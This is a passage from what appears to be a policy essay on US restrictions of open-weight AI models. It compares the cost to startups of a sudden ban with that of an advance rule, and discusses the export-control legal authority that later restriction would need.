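The sudden ban would draw more political opposition than the advance rule because the startup would lose more money at once. Suppose it earns $2,000 a day and needs two weeks to test and install a closed replacement. Under the ban, it loses $28,000 in revenue and spends $7,500 on an engineer, a total of $35,500. Under the advance rule, it loses nothing immediately. If it later decides to switch, it spends the same $7,500 but can keep its product running while it does so. A thousand such startups would together lose $35.5 million in two weeks under the ban, and all of them would have a reason to call Congress on the same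 day.

An emergency order that banned only the new model would do less damage, because the startup could probably go back to the previous version within a day or two. But officials could write such an order only if they already knew which models were dangerous, and finding that out requires much of the same testing as the advance rule.

Later restriction would also need legal authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in June the department relied on two powers, one to set interim controls on emerging technologies and another to tell a company that particular exports need a licence. Both concern exports, so they would be a weak basis for telling an American hospital to stop running a model on its own computer.

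If the new model came from Moonshot, criminals could download it in either case. The government could still act on the first day, before any startup had built on the model, and forbid American hosts to offer it. That would keep the cost to businesses low but do much less for safety unless the Chinese government also blocked the release.
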